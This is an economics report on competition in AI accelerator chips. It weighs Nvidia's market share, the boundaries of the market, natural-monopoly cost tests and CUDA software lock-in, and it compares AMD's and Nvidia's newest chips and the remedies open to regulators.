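# Natural monopoly or software lock-in: diagnosing concentration in AI accelerators and choosing a remedy

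## The chips, the suppliers and the two explanations

An AI accelerator is a chip designed or adapted for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company that first became known for video-game graphics chips, sells most of them. For the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centres, and a gross margin of 74.8%. This margin means that the goods Nvidia sold cost it about a quarter of what customers paid.

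One explanation for Nvidia's position is scale, since a single supplier may be the cheapest way to serve the market. Another is lock-in, since customers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would find it costly to switch. A government needs to know which explanation is closer to the truth before it acts on the concentration or defends leaving it alone. To judge that, it needs to know something about what the chips do and who makes them.

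### What an accelerator does

A computer stores an AI model as a very large set of numbers called weights. To run the model, it converts the user's text or image into numbers and combines them with the weights through billions of multiplications and additions. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, is poorly suited to this because it works largely in sequence. Engineers developed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw video game images, but it also suits AI because it has thousands of small cores that work in parallel.

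Some companies design custom chips for AI and little else. Chips like these are called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), and the best-known example is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). ASICs give up flexibility for speed and efficiency. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) cautions that the line between GPUs and ASICs is blurry, and that the upfront cost of a custom chip is so high that only the largest technology firms have put one into service.

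Accelerators do two kinds of work. In training, a developer feeds a model large quantities of data and adjusts the weights until it performs well. In inference, the finished model is used, for instance to answer a question. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, said in a 2024 opinion on generative AI that inference needs more computing power as the number of users grows, so each additional answer has a real cost, which is unusual for a digital service. The consultancy Deloitte expected inference to take two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

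Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the user's input, which takes a lot of calculation. During decode, it produces the answer one word or fragment at a time, and memory speed matters more. Nvidia now offers a separate chip for each phase, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) explains. The Rubin GPU, with 288 gigabytes of memory, handles prefill. The Groq 3, which handles decode, has only about half a gigabyte of memory but reads it nearly four times as fast.

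The split between training and inference also affects competition. A company that runs the same model for millions of users every day can justify developing a custom chip and the software for it. Meta, for example, runs much of its inference on its own chips but still buys Nvidia's to train its most advanced models.

### One chip from design to rack

The Rubin GPU is a convenient chip to follow. It belongs to Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

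Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. Its engineers design the circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. According to the OECD, designing a chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars. Accelerator designers soon have to start again, because a new generation appears every one or two years.

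Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then fabricates the design, printing its circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and cutting the wafers into dies. The printing requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Each Rubin GPU contains two dies with a total of 336 billion transistors.

A die that calculates this fast would sit idle if data reached it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) prevents this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the die. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Memory has become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that it made up about two-thirds of component costs at the four leading American chip designers by the end of 2025.

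Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI estimated that chips of the 2025 generation were fabricated roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packaged roughly eight weeks before.

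Contract manufacturers finish the products. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the firms that build complete systems. The flagship product, the Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, is a whole rack in which Nvidia's own high-speed links connect 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. Buyers of the rack get Nvidia's networking along with its chips, so changing supplier later would involve more than replacing the chips.

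Shortages at these steps make Nvidia's sales harder to interpret. Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. Memory then took its place, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Nvidia secured roughly 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026, compared with about 11% for AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. A rival with an excellent design can't sell chips it can't get packaged, so part of Nvidia's lead in any given year may come from having ordered early and in bulk.

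### The other suppliers

Accelerators are either merchant chips, which their designers sell to outside buyers, or captive chips, which companies design for their own data centres but may also rent out or sell.

| Company | Accelerator | Route to users | Fabricated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs, latest generation Rubin | Merchant | TSMC |
| AMD | GPUs | Merchant | TSMC |
| Google | TPU | Captive; also rented through Google's cloud | TSMC |
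| Amazon | Trainium | Captive; also rented through Amazon's cloud | TSMC |
| Huawei | Ascend | Sold in China and used in Huawei's own cloud | SMIC |

AMD, Nvidia's most direct rival, turned to AI later and has struggled to catch up, although it has since won a large agreement to supply OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Google and Amazon instead sell computing time on their own chips. The AI developer Anthropic has committed to using up to one million of Google's TPUs, and by October 2025 it was also running on roughly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at an Amazon site in Indiana. At that scale, these chips are a real alternative to Nvidia's for at least some buyers.

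Most of these companies design their chips with a partner. Broadcom has helped Google design seven generations of TPU and is developing an accelerator with OpenAI, while Marvell has worked with Amazon and Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware, the two have about 95% of this co-design business. A firm with enough demand to justify its own chip can therefore hire much of the expertise, which lowers the barrier to entry.

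China has become a separate case. American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips there, and the Chinese government encourages companies to buy from domestic suppliers. *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis of the rivalry between the two countries, concludes that Nvidia has largely conceded the Chinese market to Huawei. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's chips on an older process, with a reported yield (the share of chips that work) of only about 20%.

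### CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs. It consists of extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that translates code into instructions for the chip, libraries of ready-made routines, and debugging tools. Nvidia introduced it in 2006, when few people used GPUs for anything but graphics. It runs on every GPU the company makes but not on other firms' chips. Nvidia says that more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and the company's other software tools, and that over half of its engineers work on software. The OECD says CUDA has "in essence become the industry standard". AMD offers a counterpart called ROCm, which is mostly open source.

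### Scale: the water network

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can produce the whole output more cheaply than two or more firms could. A town's water supply is an everyday example, because most of the cost lies in the pipes. A competitor would have to lay a second set, and the town would then pay for two networks without using any more water. The OECD mentions fibre and energy networks as possible natural monopolies at a local level.

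The natural monopoly argument for accelerators begins with the fixed cost of design. Nvidia must pay this cost before it sells any chips, and it is the same for ten thousand chips as for ten million. A second designer would have to spend the money again, much as a second water company would have to lay its own pipes. Nvidia also spreads its research costs over gaming, professional graphics and cars, which all use the same underlying technology.

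The parallel is inexact in places. Pipes last for decades, but a chip design becomes dated within a year or two, which gives rivals a new chance to compete each time. Several companies already pay for their own designs, which would be odd if a second design were hopelessly uneconomic. The natural monopoly argument may fit the factories better than it fits Nvidia, because advanced fabrication has the highest capital costs and TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals. Chip design can be expensive without meeting the formal cost test for a natural monopoly.

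### Lock-in: the keyboard layout

Most English-language keyboards still use the QWERTY layout of nineteenth-century typewriters. A typist who switched to a faster layout would face weeks of slow work while she relearned the keys. This is a switching cost, which is what a buyer must spend or lose to move from one supplier to another. Her colleagues' keyboards, the typing courses and the library's computers would also still use QWERTY. QWERTY is useful to her partly because everyone else uses it. This is a network effect, which means that a product's value to each user rises with the number of other users.

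Switching costs and network effects are distinct. A company with a million lines of CUDA code would face a switching cost even if it were Nvidia's only customer. The network effect comes from other developers, who write libraries, answer questions and arrive at new jobs already trained in CUDA. When both arise in software and give a supplier market power, the result is software lock-in.

Some of the evidence for a network effect comes from Nvidia itself. It tells investors that a growing number of developers "increases the value of our platform for our customers". It also complains that its exclusion from China has helped competitors build larger developer communities, which they can use to challenge it elsewhere. Nvidia has an interest in arguing against export controls, so the complaint deserves some skepticism, but it depends on the same network effect.

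Customers face barriers to switching besides software. The OECD lists multi-year contracts with volume commitments and the expense of refitting a data centre's power and cooling for different hardware, and opening up CUDA would remove neither.

### Two rival accounts

Customers who stay with Nvidia may be locked in, or they may simply be satisfied. Economists have long had a similar dispute about QWERTY, arguing over whether any other keyboard layout is much faster. If Nvidia's customers are satisfied, it may lead because it makes a better product, and its profits may be the reward for an early and risky investment. The OECD takes this possibility seriously, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a standard caution from the economics of competition that high concentration can mean that efficient firms have won customers.

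The technical evidence is mixed. Google's seventh-generation TPU comes close to Nvidia's Blackwell in calculations per second. Google, a vendor with an interest in the comparison, estimates that its own cost of ownership is about 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia server. But Nvidia rates Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, at five times Blackwell's speed for inference.

A less flattering explanation would be exclusionary conduct, which means practices a dominant firm uses to keep rivals out without offering customers a better deal, such as loyalty rebates or refusing to supply buyers who also deal with a competitor. The Autorité de la concurrence recorded concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. It had also carried out a dawn raid in the graphics card sector in September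 2023. A raid opens an inquiry but does not prove wrongdoing, and lock-in can arise without any unlawful act.

These accounts can all be partly true. A good product attracts developers, the code they write for it makes it harder to switch, and a firm in that position has the means and a motive to shut rivals out. A large market share and a high margin are consistent with each account.

### Why the diagnosis matters

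If scale explains Nvidia's position, dividing the market among several suppliers would raise the cost of every chip. The sensible course would be to accept one supplier and supervise its prices and terms, or to make it share what rivals cannot afford to duplicate. If lock-in explains it, the remedy should make it easier for customers to leave. One option is an interoperability remedy, which is an order or rule that lets rival products work with the dominant firm's software. Exclusionary conduct would call for a ban on the practice in question, and no remedy is needed if Nvidia simply has a better product.

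A wrong diagnosis could lead to a remedy that fails or makes the problem worse. If Nvidia is a natural monopoly, forcing it to open CUDA would do little for competitors, because they still could not match its costs. If customers are instead locked in by software, price regulation would leave them as dependent on Nvidia as before, and lower chip prices could give them less reason to look for another supplier.

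## Where the market's boundary lies and who holds how much of it

Published estimates of Nvidia's share run from about 60% to more than 90%. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about which products belong in the market, so a competition authority has to settle that first.

### The price-rise test

Authorities usually draw the boundary with the hypothetical monopolist test. They start with a narrow group of products, such as Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre GPUs, and ask whether a single firm controlling all of them would profit from a small but lasting price rise, normally of 5 to 10%. If the rise would drive away too many customers to be profitable, they add the closest substitute and repeat the test. The market is the smallest group for which the rise would be profitable.

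The share of sales the monopolist can lose before a price rise becomes unprofitable depends on its profit margin. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a 75% margin that is close to Nvidia's gross margin. The monopolist earns $75 on each chip, or $80 after a 5% rise, so the rise increases its profit only if it loses less than 6.25% of its sales. In general the limit is *x* / (*x* + *m*), where *x* is the price rise and *m* the margin, both as fractions of the original price. With a 30% margin, it could lose about 14% of its sales before the same rise became unprofitable.

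When margins are high, losing a few customers is enough to make a price rise unprofitable, which seems to point to a wide market. But high margins also suggest that customers are not very sensitive to price, since otherwise the firm could usually have profited by cutting its price to win many more of them. Shortages make the test harder still, because a customer who accepts a higher price when every rival has sold out may not do so once supply recovers.

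### When prices are already high

The test can mislead when a firm already charges a monopoly price. Such a firm has raised its price until a further rise would drive too many customers away, so even poor substitutes look like competitors. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1956. The chemical company DuPont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than a fifth of all flexible packaging. The Court accepted flexible packaging as the market and found no monopoly. Critics replied that buyers were turning to foil and waxed paper because DuPont had made cellophane so expensive.

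The problem is smaller in a merger review, where the authority wants to know whether a deal would raise prices from today's level. A government asking whether Nvidia already has market power should start from the competitive price, which nobody knows. It cannot infer that price from Nvidia's gross margin, which also has to pay for research and design. The more useful evidence is what each chip can do and what customers did when prices or supply changed.

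### Merchant chips alone, or captive chips too

The fullest official treatment of the boundary is the European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019), which cleared Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia argued that the market included every kind of data-centre processor, including the TPUs Google had designed for itself. The Commission disagreed after questioning rivals, server makers and customers. The end customers who answered had bought Nvidia's GPUs for every GPU-accelerated data centre they procured between 2017 and 2019, and had considered either AMD's GPUs or no alternative at all. Custom chips seemed too inflexible for a buyer with many kinds of work. The Commission settled on a worldwide market for "discrete" (stand-alone) data-centre GPUs. It excluded gaming GPUs, partly because Nvidia's licence terms keep them out of data centres.

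The Commission examined the same product again in 2024, when it reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. According to the European Union's note to the OECD, it asked whether the deal could strengthen Nvidia's dominant position in discrete data-centre GPUs. By late 2025 it had also begun preliminary inquiries into specialised chips, covering GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators.

The 2019 evidence is dated because much of it concerned scientific supercomputing, and Google's chips have since gained very large outside users. In that evidence, cloud companies told the European Commission that some customers insisted on GPUs, and the decision suggests that these customers may already have tuned their work for CUDA. If software stops customers from leaving, the price-rise test produces a narrow market in which Nvidia has a high share. An authority that then cited that share as further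 proof of lock-in would be counting the same fact twice.

Captive chips can also restrain Nvidia even if they are never sold, because each TPU in a Google data centre may replace a GPU that Google would have bought. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025 and accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or roughly $18 billion. A company that buys both on this scale can shift its spending when prices change, provided its own chips are available. One industry analyst says that a shortage of TPUs has led Google to buy more GPUs.

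Large buyers' option to build their own chips may do little for smaller buyers. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, pay Nvidia less than its average customer does. If Nvidia can set prices customer by customer, Google's ability to build a chip protects Google but not a university. Competition authorities sometimes define a separate market around buyers whom a seller can single out for different prices. The chips hyperscalers build for themselves would then belong in the market for hyperscalers, and would count for other buyers only as far as those buyers can rent them.

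### Training or inference, chips or rented computing

Custom chips have competed most successfully in inference, so an authority might treat training as a separate market. The main argument against this is that the same Nvidia GPU can do both jobs. If Nvidia cannot tell how a buyer will use a chip, it cannot charge more for training, and buyers who could switch to other chips keep the price down for those who could not. Nvidia's new inference-only chips weaken this argument, since it can price them separately. Even if the markets were split, Nvidia might not prove weak in inference. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes its dominance as spreading from training to inference.

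Many AI developers rent computing power instead of buying chips. In 2019 the European Commission asked customers whether higher GPU prices would lead them to rent a cloud company's own accelerators, such as TPUs. The large majority said no. Some cited cost, and European universities and research centres also cited their funding arrangements and a reluctance to move data to non-European clouds. An AI company choosing a supplier today might well answer differently.

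The rental business looks more competitive than chip supply. Copenhagen Economics (2026), in a paper apparently prepared for Amazon's cloud business, points to more than 100 providers of computing for generative AI. But five hyperscalers owned 71% of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Competition among companies renting out Nvidia chips limits the mark-up on rentals but not the price Nvidia charges for them. Rented TPUs do give customers an alternative to Nvidia's chips, without the expense of building a data centre.

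Renting also separates a chip's supplier from its owner and its user, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds a count by user to earlier counts of sales and ownership. At the end of 2025, Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company because of its TPUs, although Nvidia had supplied far more.

### China apart

In 2019 the European Commission found that competition worked the same way wherever a data centre was located. Export controls have since changed that for China, where buyers cannot freely choose Nvidia's best chips. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of accelerators shipped in China at 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28%.

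The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), reports shipments of 678,000 Nvidia chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 Huawei chips. Nvidia's 34% share is higher than one might expect from *Stack battles*, which holds that Nvidia has largely conceded China. It is also hard to reconcile with ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), which in June described Huawei as overtaking Nvidia there. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, and a unit count gives an old or deliberately weakened chip the same weight as a new one.

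Even within China, Nvidia's share depends on which chips count. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that accelerators other than GPUs overtook GPUs in the same half-year, with 1.016 million units. IDC's figures imply a total of about two million accelerators. If all of Nvidia's accelerators were GPUs, it had about 70% of the GPUs, twice its share of all accelerators. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia keeps its lead in training the most advanced models, so its share may be different again there.

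### How the share moves

Epoch AI, which publishes the most detailed public count of AI computing capacity, finds that Nvidia chips make up most of the world's total. It estimates chip numbers from company revenues, prices and analysts' reports, then converts them into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. The count covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but omits those that Meta and Microsoft design, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. The conversion uses each chip's maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so it ignores differences in memory and software and works best for training. A chip designed for fast decoding could be worth more to its buyer than its H100 equivalent implies.

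Current sales are a better guide to the competition a supplier faces now than capacity built up over several years. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025, also in H100 equivalents: 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The table shows Nvidia's share of those shipments under three market boundaries. Its last column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration that reaches 10,000 for a pure monopoly.

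| Suppliers in the market | Nvidia's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 66% | 4,820 |
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 89% | 8,020 |
| Nvidia and AMD | 93% | 8,680 |

Google supplied 22% of the five-firm total, and AMD and Amazon about 5% each. Leaving out Google and Amazon raises Nvidia's share by 23 percentage points. Whether shares are measured by the stock of chips or by sales over a period probably matters less, because sales have grown so fast that most of the stock is recent. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

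Revenue shares differ from shares of computing power because captive chips have no market price. Suppose Nvidia and a cloud company each supply half of all computing power with chips that cost $25 each to make. Nvidia sells its chips for $100, while the cloud company records only the cost of its own. Nvidia then has 80% of the money but 50% of the computing power, and raising its price would increase its revenue share.

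TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026) valued the market for AI processors and accelerators at $58 billion in that quarter. Nvidia's revenue from computing products averaged $37 billion a quarter between February and October 2025, based on figures from Epoch AI. Dividing the second figure by the first gives Nvidia a share of about 64%. Its share in the third quarter was probably higher because its sales were rising, but the estimate is rough because the two figures do not cover quite the same products.

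Other published shares differ for similar reasons. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of AI chips at about 70%, without saying whether it meant revenue, units or computing power. Akimitsu uses analysts' estimates that put one firm at 86% of accelerators in 2025. For discrete data-centre GPUs, *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, by the Dutch campaign and research group SOMO, cites 80 to 90% from the European Commission's merger decisions and more than 90% from estimates for 2026. The most recent worldwide figure is "about three-fifths" of AI computing power, from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* in November 2026.

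The figures of 86% for 2025 and 60% for late 2026 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a collapse in Nvidia's share. Nvidia may still be losing some share to custom chips. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that shipments of custom chips will grow by 44.6% in 2026 and those of merchant GPUs by 16.1%. If that continues, whether captive chips are counted will matter more every year.

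### What the concentration index can show

The HHI is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so large firms get extra weight. With Voronoi's figures for all five suppliers, Nvidia contributes 65.6², or about 4,300 points, and Google 21.6², or about 470. The other three add fewer than 60, for a total of about 4,820. Giving their combined 13% to one firm would raise the total to only about 4,930, so uncertainty about the smaller suppliers hardly affects the result. A firm with an 86% share contributes about 7,400 on its own.

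US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023, as Akimitsu notes. A single firm with 43% of a market puts it above 1,800, and every worldwide estimate of Nvidia's share is at least that high. China is closer to the threshold. The six suppliers for which IDC's shares are public give an index of at least 2,040, which is above the current threshold but below the old one. Cloud infrastructure, at 1,410, is below both.

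Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For accelerators, that is 2.1 firms at an index of 4,820 and 1.4 at 7,400. This number is easier to picture than the index but contains no more information.

Neither number can identify a cause, because the formula uses only market shares. A leader with 65% adds the same 4,225 to the index whether its share comes from scale, software lock-in, a better chip or exclusionary conduct. Akimitsu cites a warning from the economist Steven Berry and colleagues against inferring market power from concentration. Their field has largely abandoned that practice and instead studies industries one at a time. For accelerators, that means finding out what a second supplier's chips would cost to design and make, and what customers do when a rival offers a better deal.

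## Testing chip design and manufacture for natural monopoly

Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs. Let C(*q*) be the lowest cost at which a firm can produce an output *q*. A market with a total output *Q* is a natural monopoly if

C(*Q*) < C(*q*₁) + C(*q*₂)

for every way of splitting *Q* between two firms, and if one firm is also cheaper than any split among three or more. Economists call this property subadditivity. William Baumol set out the test in a 1977 article and developed it with John Panzar and Robert Willig in their 1982 book *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure*.

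A single product passes the test if its average cost keeps falling as output grows, but it can also pass without this. If average cost is lowest at 100 units and rises slightly after that, one firm may still make 110 units more cheaply than two firms making 55 each. For a company with several products, economies of scope (the savings from making them together) also matter. Nvidia has some because its research also serves gaming and cars, and AMD has some because it also makes processors for PCs and games consoles.

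### What a second designer would add

Suppose it costs *F* to design a chip and *c* to make each one. One firm can supply *Q* chips for *F* + *cQ*. Two firms spend 2*F* + *cQ* between them, however they divide the output, so one firm is cheaper by *F*. Any industry with a fixed cost and a constant unit cost therefore passes the test for natural monopoly. Carmaking would pass, because a second carmaker has to design a second car, yet few people would want only one carmaker.

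Knowing only that an industry passes the test therefore helps a government very little. The proportion by which the duplicated cost raises the industry's total cost, *F* / (*F* + *cQ*), is more useful.

| Design cost | Production cost | One firm | Two firms | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| 20 | 160 | 180 | 200 | 11% |

When output doubles from the first row to the second, the cost penalty for having a second designer falls by almost half. One firm is still cheaper, but the smaller saving is easier to give up in exchange for competition.

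Nvidia's accounts provide rough figures for the same calculation. For the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $7.05 billion of research and development (R&D) and $24.08 billion in cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sold. If all the R&D is a fixed cost and cost of revenue rises in proportion to output, a second firm that repeated Nvidia's entire R&D programme would raise the industry's costs by 7.05 / (7.05 + 24.08), or 23%. The latest results, for the quarter to 25 October, imply a cost of revenue of about $29.2 billion. If R&D made up the same share of that quarter's $9.2 billion in operating expenses as in the July quarter, the increase would be about 21%.

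The R&D figure includes software, which is a fixed cost, like design, because a library costs the same to write however many chips run it. If software took half the R&D budget, roughly its share of Nvidia's engineers, and a rival could reuse that software, the penalty would fall from 23% to about 11%. Some of the apparent economy of scale in chips may therefore be the cost of writing separate software for each brand.

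These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Nvidia's R&D spending also covers work on robots and cars, and on future chips that it expects to sell in larger numbers, so 23% may be too high. But cost of revenue includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, which are a cost to Nvidia but use no labour or materials. If those profits made up a third of cost of revenue, the penalty would be about 31%.

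A real second supplier may also spend much less than Nvidia. In the quarter to September 2025, AMD reported about $2.1 billion in R&D and $4.5 billion in cost of sales, so R&D was 32% of the two combined. That percentage is higher than Nvidia's because AMD spreads its R&D over fewer sales, but the amount is much smaller and covers all of AMD's products. Adding AMD's R&D spending to Nvidia's costs for the July 2026 quarter would raise them by 7%, or by 14% if AMD's R&D budget had doubled by then.

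The extra cost also looks smaller next to what customers pay. Nvidia's R&D in the July quarter was 7.3% of its revenue. If competition from a second supplier cut prices by more than that, customers would save more than repeating the R&D would cost. Much of that saving would come out of Nvidia's profits, however, so not all of it would be a gain to the economy.

High fixed costs have not reduced the AI model industry to a single supplier, although AI models look like a stronger case for natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards it because they are very expensive to train and cheap to run. Three years later, several companies still compete at the frontier. Akimitsu finds that the largest provider had only 19% of usage in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests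 to different companies' models. OpenRouter is only one service and includes models well behind the frontier.

### Entry and the threat of entry

Several companies make accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, but this does not disprove natural monopoly. When prices are far above cost, a second supplier can make money even if one firm could serve everyone more cheaply.

Nvidia's figures give a rough idea of how large a rival must be to break even. If Nvidia's combined R&D and production cost per chip is set at 100, R&D accounts for 23, and the average price in the July quarter was 309. A rival with the same total R&D budget and the same production cost per chip, but a tenth of the output, would have ten times the R&D cost per chip. Its combined cost per chip would be about 304, so it would just break even before sales and administration costs. If prices halved, it would need about 29% of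 Nvidia's output to do so.

At the end of 2025, Google was shipping about a third as much computing power as Nvidia, which would be enough in both cases to support an R&D budget as large as Nvidia's. AMD was shipping about 8% as much as Nvidia, which would be too little in either case, but AMD spends far less on R&D. Lower prices would therefore put more pressure on small suppliers than on Google, and some of today's competition may depend on Nvidia's high prices.

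Even a natural monopolist might have to keep its prices low if other firms could easily replace it. Baumol, Panzar and Willig called a market contestable when a newcomer has access to the same technology, can undercut the existing supplier before it responds, and can leave without losing its investment. The usual example is an airline route, because an aircraft is a large fixed cost but an airline that gives up one route can use the aircraft on another. In a perfectly contestable market, a single supplier cannot charge more than its average cost, because a newcomer would take its customers.

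Chip design is far from this ideal because its costs are sunk, so a firm cannot recover them if it leaves the market. A failed accelerator design has little resale value. A new design also takes years to develop, which gives Nvidia time to cut prices or release a better chip. Hyperscalers are a more credible threat than start-ups because their own AI work is large enough to provide a new chip's first orders.

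Even hyperscalers that design their own chips depend on Nvidia. On its August 2026 earnings call, Nvidia (2026) said that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. If Amazon could easily replace these with its own chips, it would have had less reason to place such a large order.

### When research costs grow with the market

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (John Sutton, 1991) offers a different explanation for concentration. If the cost of entry is fixed, a larger market should have room for more firms. In a simple version of the model, customers spend a total of *S*, and *n* identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each earns *S*/*n*² before paying an entry cost of *F*, so firms keep entering until *n* = √(*S*/*F*). With *S* at 100 and *F* at 4, the market supports five firms. If *S* rises to 400, it supports ten.

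Sutton argued that firms can choose to raise the entry cost. When buyers will pay a lot for a better product, a larger market makes it worth spending more on research, and rivals have to match the spending or fall behind. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost because competition determines how large it is. A market can therefore grow without becoming less concentrated. If the entry cost *F* rises from 4 to 16 while market size *S* rises from 100 to 400, there is still room for only five firms.

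Nvidia's accounts fit part of this pattern. Its R&D spending rose by 64% in the year to July 2026, while its revenue rose by 106%. In the simple model, a market that grew by 106% would have room for 43% more firms if the entry cost did not change, but only 12% more if that cost rose as fast as Nvidia's R&D. The growth in R&D also kept up the cost of having a second designer. A year earlier, duplicating Nvidia's R&D would have added 25% to costs. That figure fell only to 23%, but would have fallen to 15% if the R&D budget had not grown.

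One year is short, and a company can't hire engineers as quickly as it can raise sales. The market is also likely to keep growing. On the same August call, Nvidia said capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers was expected to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. If research budgets grow more slowly than chip sales, the case for a single designer will weaken.

A second chip designer, unlike a second set of water pipes, may find a better design or push the leader to improve. The subadditivity test leaves out this benefit because it compares the cost of producing a given output with one firm or several, and takes the product as fixed. Merging two research teams might therefore save money and still leave customers worse off.

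How far a race concentrates the market depends on whether buyers want the same thing. In later work, Sutton argued that research can split into separate lines when customers have different needs, so the leader in one line does not take over the others. AI accelerators show some signs of this, since prefill and decode favour different hardware. But large suppliers are moving into the specialists' markets. Nvidia's accounts for the July quarter include a $2.9 billion payment labelled "Groq, Inc.", and its decode chip carries the Groq name. AMD has made a similar deal with Cerebras, another specialist in fast inference, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

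### AMD's MI455X beside Nvidia's Rubin

AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, is a good test of whether a smaller designer can match Nvidia's hardware. The table uses specifications from Shan and colleagues. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

| | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process for the main dies | 2 nm | 3 nm |
| Peak speed, 8-bit arithmetic | 20 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
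| High-bandwidth memory | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Data rate per memory pin | 7.6 Gb/s | 10.7 Gb/s |
| GPUs in the flagship rack | 72 | 72 |

On paper, AMD's chip is faster than Nvidia's and has 50% more memory. This is evidence against the idea that only a company with Nvidia's budget can design a leading accelerator. But the speeds are theoretical peaks, and the performance users get also depends on the software and the rest of the rack.

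AMD also used more resources to get there. Its package contains 3,470 square millimetres of logic silicon, by far the most of any package now shipping, and its main dies use a newer process, yet its peak speed is only 14% higher. Shan and colleagues blame weaknesses in AMD's GPU circuit design. If they are right, the MI455X probably costs more to make than an Nvidia chip of the same speed would. That would be a reason to prefer Nvidia's design, but it would not make Nvidia a natural monopoly, because a more capable rival could close the gap.

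The comparison also shows how customers can gain from a second designer. Nvidia raised its target for Rubin's memory speed well beyond the industry standard, and Shan and colleagues say it did so because AMD's chip would otherwise have had much more bandwidth. The change forced memory makers to rework their products and delayed Rubin, but Nvidia's customers got a faster chip.

AMD has had more trouble with its first large rack, Helios. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues described a slow start to production, with reliability problems in the backplane, the panel that connects the rack's components. Signals weaken so much along the copper wiring that up to 85% of the links need extra chips to restore them, which adds more than 550 chips per rack. AMD also has to buy its main switches from Broadcom, the only company that sells fast enough ones. Nvidia makes its own switches and can design the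 chips and the rack together.

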